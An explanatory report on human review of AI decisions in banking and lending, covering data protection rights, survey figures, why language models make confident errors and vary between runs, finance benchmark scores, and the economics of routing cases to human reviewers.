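# Human review of AI decisions in financial services and the legal right to it

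## How financial firms use AI to decide about customers

Banks, lenders and insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets credit, which payments to stop and how to answer complaints. Some of these systems are statistical models that score applications, a design that is decades old. Others are language models, which produce text piece by piece from learned probabilities and which most firms adopted only in the last few years. The output sometimes takes effect automatically and sometimes goes first to an employee, who may or may not change it.

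There are two reasons to involve a person in these decisions, and they apply to rather different cases. The practical reason is that AI makes mistakes, and a person might catch them. The legal reason is that data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom lets people demand human review of certain automated decisions, whether or not the AI made a mistake. "Review" here means that a person examines the case and has the power to change the outcome.

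### Three cases

The customers below are invented, and so are the numbers, but firms do use AI for all three kinds of work.

A self-employed designer applies online for a credit card. The lender's software combines the application with a file from a credit reference agency, a company that collects records of people's borrowing and repayment. A scoring model, which turns a person's data into one number, uses both to estimate a 7% chance that the designer will fall seriously behind on repayments within a year. The lender accepts anyone below 5%, sends applications between 5% and 6% to an underwriter (an employee who assesses credit risk) and refuses the rest. The designer gets a refusal within seconds, and no employee has seen the application.

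The refusal could have been a mistake in two ways. The agency's file might contain a stranger's unpaid loan, in which case the 7% is false and anyone who looked at the papers could show it. Or every input might be correct and the designer would have repaid anyway, as about 93 in 100 people with an accurate score of 7% would. Nobody can point to an error in the second case, but the designer is left just as badly off, with more expensive borrowing or none. Wrongly approving an applicant also does harm, because someone who gets a card they cannot afford may end up in debt.

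In the second case, a bank customer sends £4,000 to a new landlord late on a Friday. A fraud model compares the payment with the customer's past behaviour and with known frauds, and gives it a risk score above the bank's threshold. The software immediately blocks the payment, freezes the account and queues an alert for a fraud analyst, who reaches it on Monday. By then the customer has lost the flat and spent a weekend without a working bank card. The bank automates the freeze because stolen money can be gone in minutes and the customer might never get it back, but this means a person examines the case only after the harm has begun.

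The third customer complains that a bank charged £180 in overdraft fees after agreeing by telephone to waive them. A language model reads the complaint, the account history and the call notes, then drafts a summary and a reply. In the draft, the model writes that the notes contain no such agreement, but there is one in the record of a second call. The complaints handler, who has forty more letters to answer, finds the draft clear and courteous and sends it. The customer loses £180 and may well drop a valid complaint, because they have no access to the notes and little reason to doubt a confident letter from the bank.

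Fraud detection was the most common of these uses in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), in which 33% of firms said they used AI for it. Customer support, including chatbots, was the use firms most expected to add, with a further 36% planning it within three years.

### Scores, drafts and decisions

The credit and fraud models each produce a number about a defined future or hidden fact, so a firm can check their output in bulk. For example, the lender can wait a year and count how many of the customers who scored 7% fell behind. The complaints model produces summaries, and no later event shows whether a summary was faithful. Somebody has to compare it with the file, which is most of the work the model was meant to save.

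In 2024 gradient boosting, an older method that builds a score from many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones, made up 32% of the AI uses that firms reported to the Bank of England. Foundation models, which developers train on broad data and firms then adapt to many tasks, made up 17%. Language models are the best-known kind of foundation model. In the next survey, two years later, generative AI, which produces text, images or code, accounted for 56% of reported AI systems, according to *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) from the technology news site DIGIT. The surveys' categories don't match exactly and different firms answered, so these figures don't establish that the share tripled. The shift towards generative AI is still hard to doubt, and *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative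 Finance (CCAF), describes the same shift worldwide.

A score or a draft is a recommendation, which someone or something still has to act on, while a decision changes the customer's position. The designer was refused a card because the 7% was above the lender's ceiling. A person set that ceiling, perhaps months earlier, for all applicants at once, but nobody considered the designer's case individually.

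When a language model drafts the decision on a customer's complaint, it formally only recommends and the handler decides. But if the handler signs every draft without opening the file, the model's recommendation is in effect the decision. A firm's organisation chart therefore doesn't reliably show who decides. Under data protection law, the test is whether a person's involvement was meaningful.

### Who answers for the decision

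Data protection law places its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. In all three cases that is the bank or lender, and buying the model from a supplier does not normally change this. DIGIT reports that outside suppliers provided 39% of AI systems in 2026, and 53% of the systems that firms classed as highly material, meaning most important to the business. Financial regulation also holds the financial firm liable, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*. Summarising a global survey, it describes this as an established regulatory standard, though it notes unresolved friction between firms and vendors over accountability.

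Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Credit scoring and fraud scoring are both profiling, since they predict a customer's conduct or judge whether it looks typical. A language model that summarizes a complaint is not obviously profiling anyone, but it would be if the bank also had it rate how credible the complainant seemed.

Two kinds of public authority oversee these decisions: financial regulators and data protection authorities. Financial regulators supervise financial firms. In the UK, the FCA oversees how firms treat customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, oversees whether they are financially sound. Data protection authorities enforce the law on personal data against any organisation, including banks. The UK's is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and each EU member state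 has its own. In the case of the frozen account, the FCA would mostly look at whether the bank's fraud controls are fair to customers overall, while the ICO would look at how the bank used this customer's data and whether the customer had a way to contest the result.

A firm has to satisfy both, and some find that hard. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, published on the UK government's website in July 2026, records complaints from industry that guidance is scattered across several sources. It recommends that the FCA, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the ICO and the competition authority consider where joint work would make their expectations clearer.

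### How much firms automate

DIGIT reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. These are the newest figures, from the fourth survey in the series, which the Bank and the FCA published on 26 October 2026.

The new material concerns AI agents: software in which a model carries out a chain of steps towards a goal, such as looking up records and then filling in a form. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents and a further 14% planned to within a year. What they let the agents do is more limited:

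- 80% of firms used agents to support decisions that people make.
- 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules.
- 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions.
- 2% had broadly autonomous agents, which start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time.

Only a minority of firms use AI agents for customer-facing work. Sixteen per cent used them for automated customer communications, or 34% including those that planned to. At most 9% expected to use agents over the coming year for sensitive tasks such as starting payments or approving customer outcomes.

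These numbers deserve some caution. The survey was voluntary, as Berchem (2026) noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* while the survey was open, and the regulators themselves warn that changes in the respondents and questions limit comparison with earlier years. The list above is also about agents, and the scoring model that refused the designer is not an agent. A lender could run that model with no human involvement and still truthfully report that it had no autonomous agents.

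The currently cited figures for automated decisions by all kinds of AI date from November 2024, when the Bank of England reported on 118 firms. It found that 55% of AI use cases had some degree of automated decision-making and that 2% had fully autonomous decision-making. A use case is one application of AI in one firm, so this 2% is a share of applications and is not comparable with the 2% for agents in 2026, which is a share of firms.

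In the 2024 survey, probably about 13% of all use cases are "semi-autonomous", meaning that the system makes a range of decisions alone but people oversee the critical or ambiguous ones. The Bank gives the figure as "24% of those", which refers back to the 55%, and 24% of 55% is about 13%. It uses the same wording in all three places where the figure appears, although people quote the 24% as a share of all financial AI. That reading could still be correct, which would make semi-autonomous systems nearly twice as common. The neighbouring 2% is a share of all use cases, and the accompanying chart is labelled as a percentage of firms, so someone may have mixed up the bases in drafting.

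The term "automated decision-making" has a much broader meaning in the survey than in data protection law. In the survey, it covers any system that automates part of a decision, including systems with a person in the loop and systems unrelated to customers, such as cybersecurity tools. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, defines it as a decision about a person that is made without meaningful human involvement and has a legal or similarly significant effect. Refusing someone credit would usually have such an effect.

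A few pages later, the same document cites the Bank's 55% as the share of financial AI that involves automated decision-making, treating the two definitions as the same. It adds that only 2% of these uses are fully autonomous, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that excludes any use with meaningful human involvement. The Bank's 2% was also a share of all AI use cases, not just these. Elsewhere, the draft gives a better indication of scale, citing a government survey in which 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data, and 10% of the large ones, reported automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO suggests that the number is low because many systems keep some human involvement.

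The 2% also does not measure how many decisions fall into the legal category, because the regulators counted systems, while the legal question arises for each decision. Neither survey includes a figure that converts one into the other. A fully autonomous system may sort IT alerts and never affect a customer. A semi-autonomous system may pass doubtful cases to staff and decide all the others alone, as the designer's lender does. That lender could accurately report its system as semi-autonomous even though no person looked at the decision the designer received.

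### The practical argument for a human reviewer

The usual case for keeping people in these processes, now that language models are part of them, has three premises:

1. Language models make errors that are hard to predict, so a firm cannot simply list the bad cases in advance and exclude them.
2. Errors of this kind are costly in financial services.
3. A person who reviewed the output would catch them.

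If all three premises hold, a firm has good reason to have a person check the model's decisions before they reach customers, at least in some cases. The second premise is the easiest to accept. The £180 letter involves a small loss, but a bank that uses one model for every complaint may repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised a similar concern in an October 2024 speech reported by The Stack. She asked what would happen if customers legally challenged several years of AI decisions and firms had to compensate them en masse.

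The third premise gets the least scrutiny, perhaps because it sounds like common sense. The ICO cites a government study in which 84% of organisations using AI reported checking its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight at all. These figures don't measure how many errors the checks find. The complaints handler's check in the third case would count towards the 84%, and the evidence on real reviewers is mixed enough that the premise needs testing on its own.

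As stated, the argument is only about language models, so it applies directly to the complaint. Extending it to the credit card or the frozen account would require a further argument, because scoring models go wrong in different ways that are easier to measure.

The legal right to human review depends on what kind of decision the firm made and how it made it, not on any of the three premises. The designer can therefore invoke it without claiming that the 7% was wrong, and a lender could not answer the request by proving that its model is accurate. The right fits the refused card well and possibly the frozen account. It may not cover the complaint if the handler really read the file before signing, even though the practical argument was made for that case.

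## Why language model outputs are not reliably accurate

A language model builds a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well that token would continue the text so far. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and pᵢ is its probability. The sum runs over all the tokens, so the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, a setting that the firm or its supplier chooses. For example, if the complaints model has written "The call notes contain" and the only possible next tokens are "no", "an" and "several", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, then their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "no" to 87%, and raising the temperature to 2 lowers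 it to 51%.

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software takes the token with the highest score.

The call notes influence the scores because they are part of the model's input. But the 67% is the probability of a token, not that the finished sentence is true, and no separate step checks the sentence against the notes.

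### Why "probabilistic" does not mean "unreliable"

It's tempting to conclude that language models are unreliable because they are probabilistic. That inference fails, because it runs together four properties that can come apart:

- Randomness: whether chance plays a part in producing the output.
- Consistency: whether the same case gets the same output again.
- Accuracy: how often the output is correct.
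- Calibration: whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy, so that 90% of the answers given 90% confidence are right.

The designer's credit score is a probability, which is useful if it is calibrated. If about 7 in 100 applicants with that score do fall behind, the lender can set prices and limits accordingly, just as people can plan around weather forecasts if a 70% chance of rain means it rains on 70% of those days. The lender can't tell which applicants will fall behind, but it knows how uncertain its predictions are.

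Removing the randomness from a language model doesn't make it accurate. If a model set to give identical answers misses a note about a call, it will miss it every time the bank runs the case. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) reports an extreme example from an experiment in which groups of AI agents built on two small models judged real credit applications. Some set-ups scored respectably for consistency because they gave almost every application the same answer.

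The nature of the errors is a stronger reason for caution. A false sentence reads as fluently as a true one, errors are hard to predict in any given case, and the model's confidence is a poor guide to where they are.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates with no sign of doubt.

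### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace such errors to the two stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate the patterns of a very large body of text. They argue that a model would produce some errors at this stage even if every sentence in the text were true.

The argument compares writing with a task that looks easier, which is to read a statement and say whether it is valid. Take a test made up half of valid statements and half of errors. Any language model can sit it: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and as an error otherwise. A model that does badly on this test is giving high probability to errors, or low probability to valid statements, and either fault shows up when it writes. The paper proves this lower bound:

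error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid responses and |E| the number of wrong ones. Their ratio is tiny for a question like a birthday, with one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the threshold. Kalai and colleagues argue that it is normally small after pretraining. If a model gave systematically too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, a simple rescaling would improve its training score, and training should already have found that improvement.

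A well-trained model will make errors wherever it can't tell true statements from false ones, and this is bound to happen with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. According to the paper, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts that appear once is a standard estimate of how much the sample has missed.

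This theory may apply only partly to a bank. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version defines a "fact" as anything the training distribution contains. A customer's call notes are not in the training data. The 2025 version also covers questions that come with supporting text, but its sharpest result is still about facts that the model has to recall. In the overdraft complaint, the model did not have to recall the second call because it had been given the record.

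The paper's example closest to that mistake is letter counting. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the question. A later model that spells the word out before answering counts reliably. This second kind of error happens when a model is poor at the task, and a better model can avoid it.

Kalai and colleagues also reject the idea that false answers are inevitable in general. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never make anything up, but it couldn't do open-ended tasks such as writing a complaint letter.

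Guessing survives the second stage of training, in which developers refine the model, often to reduce false answers. The paper attributes this to how the field grades its models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know". Guessing has the higher average score however unsure the model is, so developers who tune their models to do well on these tests are rewarding it. Nine of the ten popular tests reviewed in the paper give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth may give some, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains an invented detail.

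The proposed remedy is to tell the model a confidence target, t, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the probability of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 60% sure then expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points from answering, and does better to abstain. Kalai and colleagues think it impractical for general tests to match the penalty to real harm, since harm depends on the use and the users. A bank that is testing a model for one job is in a better position to do so.

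The proofs about pretraining seem valid under their assumptions. The explanation of why guessing persists is less certain, because a survey of scoring rules shows that an incentive to guess exists but not how much of the guessing it causes.

Language models still guess. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models independently, reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of its knowledge questions right, the highest accuracy it had measured. The model tried to answer 72.6% of the remaining questions instead of abstaining, so it gave answers that were not correct to about a quarter of all the questions.

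Some evidence also suggests that the second stage of training damages calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and clearly less so after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its answers. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the charts don't show how well calibrated today's models are, but they still give firms a reason to measure calibration on their own cases before using a model's confidence to choose which ones a person sees.

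### Same case, different answer

Language models often give different outputs for the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, a setting that should make the output identical every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then follows from a different word. The output a bank receives can therefore depend on how busy its supplier's server is.

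Thinking Machines asked one large model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, the modified version took 42 seconds to do work that had taken 26.

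Both versions were true where they split, because Queens is part of New York City. A difference in wording is not necessarily an error, which matters when interpreting the first tests on financial tasks. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran five models 16 times in each condition and counted two outputs as the same only if every character matched. At a temperature of zero, two small models gave identical outputs every time, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B did so 12.5% of the time. At a slightly higher temperature, outputs remained stable for database queries, but consistency fell to between 25% and 75% for questions about company filings.

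Khatchadourian and Franco go too far in concluding that small models suit all regulated tasks and that the largest one does not comply. Sixteen runs give a wide margin of error, 3.5% to 36% for the large model, and the consistency figures don't measure whether the answers were right. A firm that chose its model by those figures could end up with one that is more repeatable but less accurate. Both researchers work at IBM, which makes one of the two small models that scored 100%.

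Later tests cover decisions, which matter more to a customer than phrasing. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) gave models 50 invented transaction alerts to dismiss, investigate or escalate. The share of alerts on which every run gave the same decision ranged from 68% for Gemini Flash to 100% for the small Qwen 2.5 7B. IBM's Granite 3.3, which served as a text-only baseline, also scored 100%, but without looking up any customer profiles or sanctions lists. The scores aren't directly comparable because some models had three runs per alert and others eight, and more runs give more chances to disagree. A model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time will be unanimous on 73% of cases over three runs but 43% over eight.

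A newer experiment, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), tested two 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, three times on each of 100 invented compliance and data-quality cases. On average, 95.1% of Terra's runs and 94.2% of Sonnet's matched the most common decision for the case. One differing run lowers a case's agreement to two thirds, so the decisions could have been split on up to about 15% of Terra's cases and 17% of Sonnet's.

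The steps behind the decisions repeated much less often, 51.5% of the time for Terra and 45.0% for Sonnet. In three runs of one case, Sonnet searched for earlier fixes under two slightly different names. It found nothing in one run and a history of 50 similar cases in the other two, but escalated the case all three times. Some variation is harmless, but an auditor who saw only the decision would not know that one run had missed the relevant history.

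Language models' research judgements also vary between runs. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), models examined simulated market data and decided whether returns were predictable. Two runs on the same data disagreed 12% of the time for Anthropic's Opus, 15% for OpenAI's Sol and 20% for OpenAI's Terra.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) is the closest test to the overdraft complaint. Models rewrote real US consumer finance complaints in 36 styles, with instructions to keep every fact. Three small models then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions on whether to award money 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 6.3% with GPT-5-mini. The third model, Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, did somewhat better, at 2.6% to 3.3%.

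These percentages look small partly because the models rarely awarded money. GPT-4o-mini did so for 8.6% of the texts, so when at least one of two versions won money, the other did not about 36% of the time. For GPT-5-mini, the figure is about 43%.

Some of this disagreement is ordinary variation between runs, since GPT-4o-mini repeated its earlier choice on identical texts in 97.2% of cases. Some rewrites also changed a fact by accident. One AI checker flagged a material change in 3.3% of rewrites and another in 11.7%, but most of the disagreement remained when Priest excluded the flagged versions. The models responded at least 49 times more strongly to added or weakened evidence than to style. Wording probably matters little for a customer with a strong, documented case, and mostly affects borderline cases.

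Other results look much more reassuring. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made the same 6,075 financial forecasts three times each, and about 96% of the variance was between cases rather than between repeat runs. *QuantEval* (2026) found that average scores on finance questions moved by less than one percentage point between runs. Both sets of results can be true because individual decisions can flip in both directions while the average hardly moves. A stable average is good enough for comparing models, but the outcome for the person who sent the complaint depends on a single run.

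### Scores on financial work

The accuracy figures for finance are much lower than the consistency figures. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* tests the work of junior analysts, with 450 private questions about public companies and tools for searching filings and doing sums. These were some of the scores on October 29, 2026:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.44% |
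| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.88% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.54% |

An answer can earn partial credit, but it scores zero if it gets an essential fact or number wrong. The stricter measure requires every detail to be right, and the best model met it on roughly half the questions. (Vals AI gives the figure as 50.88% in one place and 55.79% in another.) Three language models grade the answers, so the scores presumably contain some grading errors. Vals AI has since replaced this version of the test and no longer runs new models on it.

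The errors are concentrated in certain kinds of work. The best score was 84.8% for analysing earnings and 81.8% for general calculations, but it fell to 52.0% for comparing companies on a common basis (which requires reconciling several documents), 49.8% for past takeovers and 34.5% for building financial models. Models often leave out details that an analyst would include. In one example, a small model produced a valuation with the right general structure but slightly wrong numbers, which a reader without the correct answers could easily accept.

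Errors are therefore partly predictable. A firm can learn that a model is weak at financial modelling and avoid using it for that work. But the firm can't tell from these scores which of the model's answers about earnings are wrong.

On CorpFin, another retired finance test from Vals AI, Claude Opus 5 has the highest score, 73.19%. Neither test involves complaints or lending decisions, and Finance Agent v2 is designed to be difficult, so 65% is not a reliable estimate of the accuracy a bank would get on its own letters. The error rate could be far lower on routine letters, but the bank would have to measure it.

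Early audits of language models as loan underwriters mainly tested whether otherwise identical applicants could get different recommendations, and found that they could. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) uses real US mortgage applications to compare the models' reasons for refusal with those the lender recorded. It measures overlap by dividing the number of reasons on both lists by the number of different reasons on either. If the lender's reasons are debt and credit history, and the model's are debt, income and collateral, the overlap is one in four, or 0.25. The average overlap ranged from 0.21 to 0.40.

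For three of the models, the overlap between the model's reasons and the lender's was slightly lower when the application listed a minority neighbourhood than when it listed a White one. The lender had not cited most of the reasons that a model added for the minority neighbourhood. The lender's list is not a definitive standard, and these were small models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Still, a low overlap is a reason to be wary of letting such a model explain a refusal, whether or not its stated reasons are its real ones.

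### How errors add up over many steps

An AI agent that handles an overdraft complaint might take 20 steps, such as finding the account, listing the fees, retrieving each call record, looking up the refund policy and drafting the reply. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Over 10,000 complaints, around 1,800 would contain at least one error. At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to about 98%, and around 200 complaints would contain an error.

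Treating errors as independent is a simplification. In practice they probably cluster in difficult cases, such as a file with two similar accounts. The same number of errors then falls on fewer complaints, so more than 82% contain no errors and the rest tend to contain several. Some errors also don't matter, because a later step corrects them or the reply doesn't depend on them.

If checks between the steps catch and correct 80% of the errors at each step, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of an error-free run rises to about 96%. A single check at the end that caught and corrected 80% of the faulty replies would in theory do just as well, but checks between steps are preferable because they are easier to do properly. It is easy to confirm that the fees add up to £180 or that the agent opened every call record on the list, and much harder to tell from a finished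 letter that a record is missing.

A check also shouldn't be prone to the same errors as the thing it checks. Running the same model twice and comparing the answers will catch some random errors, but not an omission that happens both times. Khatchadourian showed a similar problem by deleting the first recorded step from the logs of 48 runs. The repeated logs still agreed perfectly, but comparing them with a separate record of what the software had done revealed the missing step in all 48.

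### What better models would change

Models are improving quickly, so an argument based on their errors may soon be out of date. On Finance Agent v2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash from December 2025 scored 42.55%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 61.44% less than a year later. Varying outputs at a temperature of zero are an engineering problem with a known fix. In the 20-step example, a tenfold fall in the error rate per step reduces the agent's failures from nearly one complaint in five to about one in 50.

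This weakens the case for having a person read everything. If 5% of draft letters contain a serious error, a perfect reader finds one in every 20 letters. At 0.1%, the same reader finds one in every 1,000, and a real reader will probably have lost concentration long before then. For many routine tasks, the cost of checking every output will at some point exceed the harm it prevents, and some firms may already have reached that point.

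A lower error rate doesn't necessarily make the remaining errors easier to find, and a more accurate model may be no better at admitting when it doesn't know the answer. When Claude Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5 at the top of Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. But among the questions the model didn't answer correctly, the share it tried to answer also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. The two models were level on the overall index, which takes both measures into account. Better calibration would help, and Kalai and colleagues' theory doesn't rule it out, but developers have to train and test for it separately.

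Improving the model also can't prevent errors that come from mistakes in the customer's file or from future events that can't be predicted with certainty even from a correct file.

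## Choosing which cases a person should see

However good a bank's model is, some of its outputs will be worth a person's time and many won't. Triage means sorting cases so that software handles some of them and the others go to a person. For the firm this is mostly an economic choice. A review costs money every time, but it only helps if the AI was wrong and the reviewer notices. A case should therefore go to a person when

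p × d × L > c

A review is worth its cost when p is greater than c / (d × L), where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, c is the cost of a review, d is the share of errors that a reviewer catches and L is the cost of an uncorrected error.

We assume for now that reviewers never replace a right answer with a wrong one, although real reviewers sometimes do. The rule also leaves out the law, which may give customers rights over a decision no employee looked at, however small p was.

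### A worked example

Suppose an uncorrected error costs £400, a review costs £6 and reviewers catch 75% of errors. The threshold is 6 / (0.75 × 400), or a 2% chance of error. The firm has 10,000 cases in three groups:

| Cases | Chance of error | Errors | Errors a review would catch | Value of catching them | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.5% | 40 | 30 | £12,000 | £48,000 |
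| 1,500 | 5% | 75 | 56 | £22,500 | £9,000 |
| 500 | 20% | 100 | 75 | £30,000 | £3,000 |

Reviewing the riskier 2,000 cases costs £12,000 and prevents about 131 errors worth £52,500. Reviewing the other 8,000 would cost £48,000 and prevent 30 errors worth £12,000. Compared with reviewing none, reviewing all 10,000 saves £4,500, while reviewing only the riskier 2,000 saves £40,500. A firm that compared only full review with no review would correctly conclude that full review pays for itself, but would miss the larger saving.

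Triage leaves about 84 errors uncorrected. Reviewers missed 44 of them, and the other 40 are in cases that nobody reviewed. The firm has in effect accepted those 40, because finding 30 of them would cost £1,600 each.

The £400 is an average, and the cost of individual errors varies a lot. Reviewing a case with a 1% chance of a £4,000 error is worthwhile because the expected saving is £30, whereas a 5% chance of a £100 error gives an expected saving of only £3.75, too little to justify a review. A firm that ranks cases only by how likely the AI is to be wrong will therefore send its staff some cases that aren't worth reviewing ahead of others that are.

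If a better model cut every error rate tenfold, even the riskiest group would barely reach the 2% threshold, and routine review would no longer be worthwhile for any group.

### Where the rule goes wrong

The firm's estimate of p may be too low. If the true error rate among the 8,000 "safe" cases is 3%, they contain 240 errors, and £48,000 of review would have prevented 180 of them, worth £72,000. The firm is unlikely to notice, because nobody reviews those cases. A sensible precaution is to review a random sample of them. Checking 300 would cost £1,800 and reveal about one error if the true rate is 0.5%, but about seven if it is 3%. The rule would never select this sample, because it is based only on the value of correcting errors and leaves out the value of a better estimate of p.

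Estimates from past cases may also fail on new ones, such as complaints about a product launched last month or a fraud that nobody has tried before. Past records are also incomplete. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that a firm may only discover that a purchase was fraudulent if it let the purchase through. Similarly, the designer's lender will never see whether the designer would have repaid, so it can't tell from its records how many of its refusals were mistakes.

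The £6 cost of a review applies only when a reviewer has time to spare. If staff can manage only 1,000 reviews, they should take the 500 cases with a 20% chance of error and then 500 of those with a 5% chance. Each review now displaces another worth £15, so the real cost of a review is £15 and the threshold for review rises to a 5% chance of error.

Queues also delay review, which matters for payments. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, generates enough alerts to keep five analysts busy. Its half-capacity scenario has three analysts, so about two in five alerts can't be reviewed, and alerts expire once the window for acting has passed. The simulator also varies d by type of fraud. Analysts stop 85% of the account takeovers they review but only 55% of the scams in which a fraudster talks the victim into paying. With the costs in the worked example, the thresholds would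 be 1.8% and 2.7% respectively. The 85% and 55% rates are assumed, not measured, but it's plausible that fraud is harder to recognise when the customer authorised the payment.

Finally, a firm may count only its own losses. Suppose each error costs £400, of which the firm bears £80 and the customer £320. Using £80 as L, the firm gets a threshold of 10% and stops reviewing the 1,500 cases with a 5% chance of error. It saves £9,000 on reviews and loses £4,500 through extra errors, so it is £4,500 better off, while its customers lose £18,000. Better technology won't fix this, because even with a perfectly calibrated model, the threshold will be wrong if L leaves out the customer's loss.

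### From the reject option to learning to defer

*Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) traces the basic idea to C. K. Chow's work on machines that read printed characters, published in 1957 and 1970. Chow gave the machine a "reject option", which let it decline to classify a character. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) restates the best policy as rejecting whenever the expected loss from answering is at least as large as the loss from rejecting.

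If sending a case to a person is one-fifth as bad as a wrong answer, the machine should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that it doesn't matter whether the probability is 88% or 96%, because both are above the threshold. A bank therefore needs only to put each case on the correct side of its threshold. But Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are known, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites later work showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are significantly wrong.

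Chow's rule gives every rejection the same penalty, whoever reviews the case. Learning to defer, developed from about 2018, also considers how likely that person is to be right. If the model has a 70% chance of being right about a payment and the analyst on duty has a 60% chance, the model should decide. Early methods took little account of workload, so a fraud analyst who was better than every colleague would have received every case. *FiFAR* (2023), which introduced a fraud dataset, found no existing method that could keep within each analyst's workload limit. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) offered one, although it used simulated experts.

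*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. It proves that if the model's confidence is accurate, the cheapest policy is to escalate whenever confidence falls below 1 − (cost of review / cost of error). If a review costs £6 and an error costs £400, the threshold is 98.5% confidence, or a 1.5% chance of error. The worked example's threshold is a 2% chance of error because its reviewers miss a quarter of the errors, whereas the paper treats the human answer as correct by definition.

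### Can a model's confidence route cases?

The easiest way to estimate p for a language model is to ask the model how confident it is. For triage, these confidence scores have to rank cases well, which is a separate property from calibration. A model that is right 81% of the time and reports 81% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help a firm pick out the errors. A common measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

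*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of hospital records. Each system gave a verdict with a stated confidence, and a confidence threshold determined which verdicts would go to a clinician. AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.71, so stated confidence carried some information, but not much. A system's AUROC was also unrelated to its accuracy. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were right on 72.8% and 72.5% of the development cases, but to meet a target of 76% for the combined system, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a person and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%.

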